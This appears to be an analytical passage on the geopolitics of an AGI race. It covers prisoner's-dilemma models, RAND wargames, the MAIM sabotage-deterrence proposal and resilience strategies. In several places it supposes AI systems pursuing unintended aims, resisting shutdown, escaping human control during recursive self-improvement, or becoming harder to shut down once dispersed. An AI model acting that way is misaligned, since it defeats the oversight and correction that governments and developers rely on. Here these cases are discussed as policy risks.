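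- **Artificial entities.** AGI might act independently in the world, pursue aims its makers never intended and resist attempts to turn it off.
- **Instability.** The race for AGI might itself start a war, because states will act on what they believe about a rival's progress, and they may be wrong.

Only a wonder weapon would give the first state a decisive prize in one step. On systemic shifts, Mitre cites Michael Horowitz and sides with the adoption view. A planner who doesn't know which kind of change is coming has good reason to prepare for both, but the preparations can conflict. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarizes a talk from that June in which Mitre warned that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. For example, a government that rushes to get a wonder weapon first has less time to ensure it can control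 its AGI, and gives its rivals a reason to attack early.

Mitre never mentions AI improving itself in his testimony. He comes closest with the million programmers, but he discusses their effect on the balance between cyber offense and defense. Someone who builds takeoff models would first ask what happens when the company sets them to work on its next model. If r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, that model arrives sooner and the one after it sooner still. All five problems could exist without an intelligence explosion, but an explosion would leave governments much less time to deal with any of them.

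### The race as a game

The classic game-theory model of the danger Mitre calls instability is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians developed at RAND in 1950. Police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither talks than if both do. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when two countries racing to AGI would face the same dilemma.

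In their model, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. Neither knows what the other has chosen, and exactly one of them then reaches AGI. The result depends on four quantities:

- **A** is what the country that gets there first gains.
- **B** is what the other country gains, by adopting AGI after its rival has developed it.
- **x** is the probability that a country at the baseline pace gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is less than 0.5.
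- **c** is the cost to each country if either one accelerates. It covers misuse, uncontrolled AGI and conflict between great powers.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of getting there first. When both hold back, each can therefore expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If one of them accelerates, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x, and it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating is worthwhile if this is larger than 0.5A + 0.5B, which simplifies to

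(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. The right side is the danger.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for one value of c below 16 and one above it.

| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
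| Hold back (c = 10) | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate (c = 10) | 66 | 50 |
| Hold back (c = 20) | 60 | 24 |
| Accelerate (c = 20) | 56 | 40 |

If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, a country that accelerates alone gets only 56, so neither has a reason to accelerate if the other holds back. But a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets 24, when it could have had 40 by accelerating too. This is a coordination game, in which each country prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will.

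Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize verification. In a coordination game, a reliable way to see what the other side is doing may be enough to prevent a race. It isn't enough in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to accelerate even when it knows the other is holding back.

The model also assumes that both governments perceive the same risks and rewards. A race can start even if only one government underestimates the danger. For example, if American officials thought c was 10 and Chinese officials thought it was 20, the Americans would accelerate, and the Chinese would then do best to follow.

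These equations don't include automated AI research, but it would affect at least three of the four quantities. If AI progress speeds up further progress, an early lead is harder to overtake, so x falls. The gap between A and B probably widens, and c rises because there is less time for testing. An intelligence explosion would strengthen both the case for racing and the case against it, and the model can't show which effect would be larger.

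### More than one round

Governments can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which the countries choose in every round whether to accelerate or hold back. AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Until then, each country benefits from ordinary AI progress. Repeated choices let a country punish a rival that breaks a promise to hold back. Under the grim trigger strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. This threat can keep both countries holding back if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if mutual restraint benefits them more in the meantime than a race would.

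Both conditions look doubtful in late 2026. Developers that move faster have better products to sell, so restraint probably costs money in every round. Timing also matters, even without punishments, because the sooner governments expect AGI, the larger the ordinary profits from restraint must be to hold them back. The example with c at 10 shows this if each country picks one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as it earns a country about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would. At 50% it has to earn 6 more, and at 80% it has to earn 24 more.

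*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the options available to the United States and China. Sabotage is also the basis of a deterrence proposal called MAIM. In Root's simplest game, the two economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry worse. When Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to more actors, the countries can cooperate in trying to stop that spread. Repeated rounds can support restraint in Abraham's model but worsen the rivalry in Root's, so neither result applies to all long races.

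### If the winner can't keep the prize

Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI arrives in a single event and that exactly one country reaches it. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". Different abilities may arrive at different times, and a rival may be only months behind or may steal the leader's work. Coming second would then be worth more. If that value, B, is 70 instead of 20, the left side of the condition falls from 16 to 6, and a c of 10 is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma therefore depends on first place being worth much more than second, which the adoption school disputes.

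In the model, the winner also keeps the prize even if control fails. When c is 10, the winner of a reckless race still gets 90. But a government that loses control of its AGI can't use it to gain markets or win wars. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the cost and the reward as independent, and that linking them could change the result.

We can test this by adding a risk to the example. If either country accelerated, the winner loses control with probability q and gets nothing instead of A. Everything else stays the same, including c = 10.

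| q | Both hold back | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Hold back alone | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 60 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 32.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 60 | 59 | 45 | 31 | Coordination game |
| 50% | 60 | 31 | 25 | 19 | Coordination game |
| 90% | 60 | 3 | 5 | 7 | Restraint is always better |

The prisoner's dilemma disappears once q passes about 8.6%. Above 80%, the prize is worth less on average than second place, and a country is better off holding back even if its rival races. The payoffs are invented, so these percentages don't apply to the real world. But the example shows that a modest chance of losing control can remove the temptation to race while a rival holds back, even when winning is worth five times as much as coming second.

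The calculation unrealistically lets the loser keep its 20 even when the winner's AGI escapes. If loss of control instead costs both countries everything, accelerating alone stops being worthwhile at a slightly lower probability, about 7.9%. But if the rival is already racing, a country does better by racing at any q below 100%, because holding back no longer protects it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this a "suicide region", in which countries race even though they can expect to end up worse off. To avoid this, it suggests making developers liable for unsafe AGI and sharing the prize so that winning matters less.

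*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats loss of control as a cost to everyone, and allows that cost to exceed the value of a safe win. It examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interests. The two papers can be reconciled. In the example, once q is above 8%, both countries gain by agreeing not to start, but if one starts anyway, the other gains by joining in.

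That trap depends on the danger being the same whichever country wins. In RAND's payoffs, both countries suffer c even if the careful one reaches AGI first. This is odd if the main danger is a badly tested AGI, because the AGI that exists would then be the careful country's. Suppose instead that only a country that accelerated can lose control of its AGI, that both countries lose everything if it does, and that this risk replaces c. A country facing a racing rival then does better to hold back once q is above about 35%, because holding back leaves it a 30% chance of winning, and winning would avoid the disaster.

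Aschenbrenner would agree that the danger depends on who wins, but would add that it also depends on the size of the lead. A country that is far ahead can slow down at the critical moment, which lowers q, while a close race raises it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would leave less time and money for alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety. It also warns that officials who couldn't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Officials would need to be very sure that they were in a race before accepting that risk.

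Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the case for racing assumes a rival is racing or probably will. The evidence about China's intentions is mixed, and an American push for AGI could persuade China to start the race that the US feared. By contrast, in Perry World House's collection of expert papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable.

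### Rehearsing the decision

No government has yet had to make this choice, but RAND has asked people to rehearse it. RAND says participants in its Day After AGI exercises play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a security crisis. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, which works out to about 13 people per run. He describes the players as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of a scenario about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants drawn from senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

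In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. It begins with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the US government for direct support. The participants discuss the options, then recommend to the president how to respond.

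Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously participants considered measures that might speed up American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who put safety risks first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

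The prisoner's dilemma predicts roughly this, since a larger gap between A and B makes racing more attractive. But this is weak evidence that the belief causes the aggression. RAND didn't assign beliefs at random, and someone might find a first-mover advantage convincing because they already favored confronting China. The scenario also starts with a Chinese crash program, so the players never had to decide whether China was racing.

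The exercises are more useful for showing how much less the players knew than the countries in the model, which know A, B, x and c before they choose. Participants couldn't agree on how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. They had to judge whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether any advantage would last. RAND has since proposed a strategy for that kind of uncertainty, called "Freedom of Action". Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, describes the September 2026 proposal in the newsletter *Import AI 473*. It recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, because nobody yet knows which response to superintelligence would be best.

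## The proposal to deter a rival's intelligence explosion by sabotage

A state that expects to lose the race to AGI can also try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a strategy around this possibility and relies more openly on the idea of a takeoff than any other defense text. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. Their central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which any state that bids aggressively for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

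### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and his coauthors most want to deter "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from the current practice of using AI to assist human researchers. If thousands of copies of one good AI researcher made the work only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and an intelligence explosion could follow.

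The tenfold speed-up is an illustration, not an estimate, and the argument depends less on its accuracy than a takeoff model would. A government can be frightened by the thought that a rival's lead of a few months might soon grow to many years, even if it doesn't know that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to fear recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors, whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the leader might develop "superweapons", similar to RAND's wonder weapons, and keep producing new ones faster than anyone could respond. If it fails because people lose control of the AI, the result could threaten every country, including those that had no part in building it. Human oversight would be weakest during recursion, so promises of good behavior would not be enough to reassure a rival. Even a Russian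 government that trusted American intentions would still need to believe that American engineers could keep the AI under control.

The second fear, loss of control, is unusual in a defense text. Alignment researchers usually treat it as a reason for developers to slow down, but in this proposal it is also a reason for other states to attack them.

### What MAIM threatens

The threatened responses escalate from espionage and covert interference that degrades a rival's AI training, to open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest responses gives the rival a chance to back down.

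Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is fairly easy and states have strong reasons to attempt it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) supports this on practical grounds. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Hendrycks and colleagues were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that they "expect it will become the default regime".

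They do, however, want states to plan deterrence in advance. States would explain their escalation ladders to each other, separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and develop ways to inspect data centers. They would also put data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Although a defense ministry would normally harden its most valuable facilities against sabotage, the proposal is for states to avoid doing this with their AI projects, because a rival could see it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

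### Why a falling state might attack

MAIM draws on the theory of preventive war, which is much older than AI. A preemptive attack is meant to forestall one that the enemy is about to make, whereas a state attacks preventively because it expects its position to worsen over time. The political scientist James Fearon did much to formalize the reasoning behind preventive war in the 1990s.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. If they fight today, each has an even chance of taking all of it and loses 10 in the war either way, so fighting is worth 40 to each. An even split is worth 50 to each, so both prefer to settle. Now suppose one of them is about to gain superintelligence, which would let it take everything. It can promise to keep to the even split, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had superintelligence. The other state expects 40 from fighting now and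 almost nothing from waiting, so it attacks. Both would have done better if the rising state could have made a promise it couldn't break.

The weaker state doesn't need to be certain that it will be dominated to prefer acting over waiting. If it thinks the rival's project has a probability P of ending in domination, and will otherwise leave the even split in place, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − P). War beats waiting once P passes 20%. If sabotage always works and lowers the state's payoff by only 2, it is worth 48 and beats waiting once P passes 4%. Sabotage with such a small loss is therefore a more believable threat than war, but a state might also carry it out on thin evidence.

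In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains why a binding promise would be so hard to make in this case. He assumes that the United States is in the lead and that China fears domination. International pressure normally gives governments some reason to keep their word, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore it. He suggests that the US could build the promise into its AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any replacement that lacked the same rule. He doubts that Washington would bind itself in this way. The plan would also require methods for controlling AI that nobody yet has.

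Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three steps and gives his own probability for each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- In that case, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The US then backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The figures are one person's judgment, and multiplying them treats the steps as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected the US to escalate. The exercise is still useful because it shows that someone can think each step of the argument is more likely than not and yet expect the argument as a whole to fail.

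Most of this debate is about a state that has fallen behind. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also consider a state that goes to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself. A leading state that expected its rival to catch up might attack while still ahead.

### Whether nuclear weapons remove the motive

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would produce the shift in power that his theory requires. His chapter in the Perry World House collection argues that a state with well-protected nuclear forces would stay safe from conquest even if a rival had AGI. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To avoid nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to find and destroy an enemy's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden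 warheads at nearly the same time, without ever being able to test the operation beforehand. Alternatively, it would need a near-perfect defense, which the enemy could counter with decoys, unpredictable missiles or ways of delivering a bomb without missiles.

Fearon's argument implies that the weaker state in the example above can expect to keep more. If its nuclear weapons guarantee it 45 out of 100 even after its rival gains superintelligence, it would lose by starting a war worth 40 but might still gain from sabotage worth 48. So even if Fearon is right, his argument is a much stronger reason against starting a war than against interfering with a data center.

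He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. Nuclear weapons can deter a government that controls its superintelligence, but it is far from clear that they would deter the superintelligence if the government lost control. His argument therefore does not weaken the case for using MAIM to prevent a loss of control.

Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter, thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the truth about it. A government that wrongly expects AGI to cancel its nuclear deterrent may still attack. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly note that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both written about the power of AI-led research, and that states can't base their security on the hope that they are wrong. Mueller, however, concludes that the leading country should avoid overselling what AGI would do for its military. He also points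 out that China may not want to sabotage American research if it expects to copy the results and use them better.

### Seeing recursion and drawing a line

MAIM requires states to notice a dangerous project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Governments can count chips and data centers, but a new algorithm may matter more and is harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Arnold worries equally about false alarms. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence. If each side also fears that the other is about to strike because of bad information, each has a reason to strike first.

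Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections, which would make the race easier to monitor. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, David Abecassis calls this circular because states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but need a believable threat to get the inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, add that civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would have to look closely enough to learn military and commercial secrets. MAIM's defenders rightly point out that abandoning it wouldn't give any state better intelligence about its rivals, but a state that has promised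 to attack under certain conditions needs that intelligence more than one that hasn't.

Even with perfect information, governments would have to decide how much automation is too much. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing" problem because a developer can advance in steps so small that none justifies an attack. For example, a Chinese official with access to Anthropic's monthly figures on the automation of its own research during 2026 would have had no obvious month in which to recommend sabotage.

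Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. The comparison is imperfect because shutting down a foreign power grid is not routine, whereas AI companies automate a little more research every month to save time, and a vague threat is less likely to stop work they already do and regard as normal.

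Abecassis also objects that drawing the line at recursion leaves states to react at about the latest possible point, and that recursion might produce a decisive advantage in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. The speeds that takeoff modelers usually consider favor Hendrycks and Khoja, though a government that acts slowly might still run out of time. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. An outsider could monitor that more easily, but states would have to give up many benefits of AI unrelated to recursion.

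Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, offers a compromise in the Perry World House collection. He thinks a coalition could threaten force in extreme cases, such as a state removing human oversight from AI systems that conduct high-risk research. This is close to the MAIM trigger, but the state would have broken a standard set in advance, with known penalties, rather than a limit its rival had set privately. Governments would first have to agree on the standard.

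### Whether sabotage would work

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND published the first major critique of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within days of the original paper. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centers, move training elsewhere or spread the work over many sites.

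Abecassis cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It succeeded but probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but he has yet to see it stop AI development. This is plausible because development can continue if enough of a large industry survives the attack, though the results of exercises depend on the assumptions of the people who run them.

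For now, though, dispersal has drawbacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that protecting AI projects would take time and money that a developer could otherwise spend on research. Delaney thinks a saboteur might also claim, truthfully or not, to have planted hidden flaws in a rival's models to make the rival's armed forces hesitate to rely on them. A six-month delay could erase the American lead over the best Chinese models.

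That last possibility is also a problem for MAIM. If China used sabotage to slow American research while continuing its own, Washington would see it as an attempt to win the race rather than to prevent a dangerous one. Delaney expects such sabotage to provoke escalation unless China also agreed to limit its own development.

Rehman and colleagues raised a more basic objection. A state that gives up a superintelligence project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so a determined state may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja responded that MAIM can be useful without stopping every attempt. Threats aimed at recursion could steer developers toward less dangerous methods, and a state that carried on despite repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a rival down and signal to it. But it claims much less than the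 name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" does, because sabotage is not certain to cause a malfunction and the threat of it is not certain to restrain a rival.

### Whether strikes would escalate

Threats of minor sabotage are the most believable because they are the least dangerous to carry out. Mueller notes that a state can hardly threaten nuclear retaliation for a small, deniable act of sabotage, and may not know who did it. But acts small enough to hide usually do limited damage. Attacks large enough to stop an intelligence explosion would be hard to hide and would hit an industry closely tied to the victim's economy and armed forces. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

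If the sabotage in the earlier example has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, and the saboteur values that outcome at −500, the value of sabotage falls from 48 to about 21. Sabotage then beats waiting only if the probability of domination is above roughly 59%, up from 4%. These numbers are invented, but a risk of nuclear war clearly raises the threshold. A government therefore needs far better evidence of recursion to justify a missile strike than a hacking operation, and it may not have that evidence.

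Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would study the other's research "with an intensity verging on paranoia", producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that the state trying to dominate everyone else is the aggressor and that the saboteur is defending itself. They expect governments to come to accept this, as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930. Mueller notes, however, that preventive war is usually illegal under current law, though preemptive war may be legal.

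Hendrycks and Khoja's better argument is that frightened states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had written a theory of it, so it is safer to discuss the steps of escalation beforehand. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, would rather shorten the period of fear. She thinks the greatest danger lies in a long stretch in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. A faster and more open race would reduce that uncertainty, but it would also give a threatened state less time to find a response other than force.

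### The comparison with MAD

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. In their view, MAIM seems to lack four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, clear attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the ability to retaliate would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether states could keep control of the technology.

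Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test. A state practicing MAIM acts before its rival's project matures, so it doesn't need to survive an attack and retaliate. The victim also doesn't need to know who was responsible, because the risk of sabotage from anyone can discourage a project. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which they describe as preemption. They are right about retaliation and attribution, but the comparison to Iran is less reassuring about two nuclear powers, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

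The reply also concedes the most important difference between MAIM and MAD, which is that waiting is dangerous under MAIM. Mazarr argues that this inverts MAD. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, and a president who received an ambiguous warning could safely wait, since American submarines could still retaliate the next day. Under MAIM, a state that waits loses its chance to act if the rival's AI becomes powerful enough to protect itself from sabotage. For this reason, Mazarr would make AI programs more resilient, as would Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, whereas the MAIM proposal would keep them vulnerable.

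### Whether any government has adopted it

As of December 2026, no government is publicly known to have adopted MAIM as policy or formally rejected it. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest in which applying AI mattered as much as having the best model. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 was about moving faster. Abecassis asks why states have not gone beyond chip export controls to threats or sabotage if they already see AI as such a danger.

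Some preparation may well be happening in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and plan ways to disrupt it. But secret preparation wouldn't put MAIM into effect, because a threat can't deter a government that hasn't heard it. The companies now automating AI research also show no sign of having slowed down because of such a threat.

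## The view that states should prepare to ride out the transition

In 2025 and 2026, researchers at RAND argued that because nobody knows how fast or how far AI will improve, a state should make itself hard to defeat whatever happens. A government that follows this strategy doesn't have to bet that it will win a race to AGI, or that it will know when to carry out a threat of sabotage.

The work grew out of RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which began in December 2023. Mitre and Predd say the initiative aims to find out how the US government should respond if AGI emerges, though they admit that the timing is uncertain. Chorev and Predd (2025) made an early call to prepare in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, pointing out that national security leaders rarely choose their crises. George W. Bush, for example, planned to reduce America's commitments abroad until the September 11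 attacks.

### Removing the reward for striking first

During the Cold War, missiles in submarines and hardened silos removed most of the reward for a surprise attack. Frelinger and Mueller want something similar for AI. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. It would also develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons as rivals produced them. China would then gain less from sabotaging data centers if it feared an American lead, and the United States would be better prepared to counter a new Chinese weapon that took it by surprise.

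In an earlier chapter for Perry World House, Mueller explains what resilience could involve. A state can intercept attacks, hide its facilities, harden them, or spread the work over enough sites that losing one matters little. Hardening can mean protecting data centers from missiles, software from hackers, or researchers from bribery. The American AI industry has a head start because it is large and varied. But most of the costs come up front, and an enemy can aim at whatever remains unprotected. Companies may also refuse to give up efficiency for protection they don't think they need.

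The Cold War comparison fits only part of the problem. A hardened data center can survive an attack but, unlike a submarine, cannot retaliate. Hardening removes much of the reward for sabotage, but it does not help against a rival whose AI improves faster. Spreading AI over many sites could also make it harder for the owner to shut the AI down if people lost control of it.

Frelinger and Mueller don't propose to win the race or to slow AI down. They want to avoid disaster at whatever pace it develops. An anonymous blog critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), summarizes their complaint about racing, which is that it relies on five assumptions at once:

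- the United States gets to AGI first;
- the benefits come quickly;
- rivals don't attack beforehand;
- the advantage lasts;
- society copes with the disruption.

If each of the five assumptions independently had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all of them were true.

### Adding promises to protection

Rivals can't tell from a well-protected data center what its owner plans to do with it, so Mazarr combines resilience with reassurance in a proposal he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI programs and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

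Resilience is the most important element, and Mazarr defines it broadly. Besides guarding data centers, it includes stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, public training, practice in working with damaged systems, and research on AI alignment and control. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he treats the promises as a base for smaller agreements, such as cooperating against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.

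Protection and reassurance can conflict. MAIM, for example, would leave AI projects exposed so that rivals feel safe. Mueller accepts that a state can't maximize both, but points out that most protective measures add little offensive power and so should frighten a rival less than new weapons would. *Analytical Evaluation Report* objects that Beijing might still see them as preparation for a breakout. This is a good objection, because a Chinese planner who expects the United States to use AGI for coercion won't be reassured to learn that he can no longer stop it.

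Mazarr expects this fear to stay manageable because he thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Scientists will still have to validate discoveries, and factories will still have to make things. He worries more about a growing number of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, an attack on infrastructure, or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Threatening another country's data centers would do little about most of these.

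### Seven strategies and no immediate choice

In RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (November 2025), Mazarr and Agachi compared six overall strategies and looked for "no-regret" steps to start with. RAND's "Freedom of Action" paper of September 2026, as Clark recounts, aims to secure American advantage and "ensure humanity's survival with agency", meaning that people survive and still direct their own future. It sets out seven possible strategies in three families.

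| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programs |
| Coexistence | Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China, sharing control and computing power |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Coordinate informally, through voluntary commitments and independent testing, and get ready to absorb AI accidents |
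| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or, if necessary, destroy foreign programs |
| Denial | Continuity of Society | If everything else fails, build scattered, self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI |
| Acceleration | Acceleration | Rely on markets, competition and rapid improvement to make AI safe |

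RAND's version of deterrence is stricter than MAIM because the United States would also stop its own work. This partly answers the objection that a state that sabotages its rivals while continuing its own research is just trying to win.

Freedom of Action means keeping the ability to choose among these strategies later. In the meantime, the government would fund AI safety, tools that preserve human agency, and ways to monitor advanced AI and computing power and to verify agreements. It would also pay to overhaul the national security agencies and to help citizens, companies and officials respond, partly by writing emergency plans.

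### The questions alignment researchers ask

Which strategy is best depends on five uncertainties:

- **Danger proximity:** how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth the benefits. If danger is close, buying time and building defenses become more attractive.
- **Coexistence feasibility:** whether people and advanced AI can live together in a stable way. If they can't, the case for restricting AI gets stronger.
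- **Restraint feasibility:** whether states can cooperate to hold back. If not, only coercion could enforce restraint.
- **Decisive strategic advantage:** whether one actor can get far enough ahead to dictate terms. If so, acting alone may make sense for the United States.
- **Suppression feasibility:** whether technology controls can stop AI programs at home or abroad. If not, a state can press on even when others stop.

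Alignment researchers would recognize nearly all of this. They build timelines and takeoff models largely to estimate how near the danger is. Coexistence includes their central problem but is broader, because people could also lose agency by gradually handing decisions to AI systems that do exactly as they are told. Whether a lead becomes decisive depends partly on r, the returns to research effort, and on how easily followers can copy the leader.

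The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also centers on restraint and suppression. In this scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and states accept "mutually assured compute destruction". Supplements cover verification of the agreement and secret AI projects. RAND and the AI Futures Project are therefore asking many of the same questions, but the AI Futures Project has already chosen a plan.

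Defense institutions rarely list human survival as a strategic aim beside national advantage. The two aims can conflict, for example if racing makes the United States more likely to lead but also makes extinction more likely. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* discusses this kind of conflict using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the badness of suffering, and duties that come with a particular role. A president has special duties to Americans, but other people's deaths still matter. Nagel held that reasoning can't remove the tension between the two kinds of reasons.

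*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible way to reconcile the aims. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs an ecosystem in which people coexist with AI and keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture stable enough to let them build that ecosystem. On this view, a government has a selfish reason to keep its rivals from panicking. Yuan (2026), a research assistant at a Fudan University center in Shanghai, introduced a Chinese translation of the paper and singled out its claim that both powers want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". This shows that the idea interests some Chinese academics, though it is weak evidence of the Chinese government's views.

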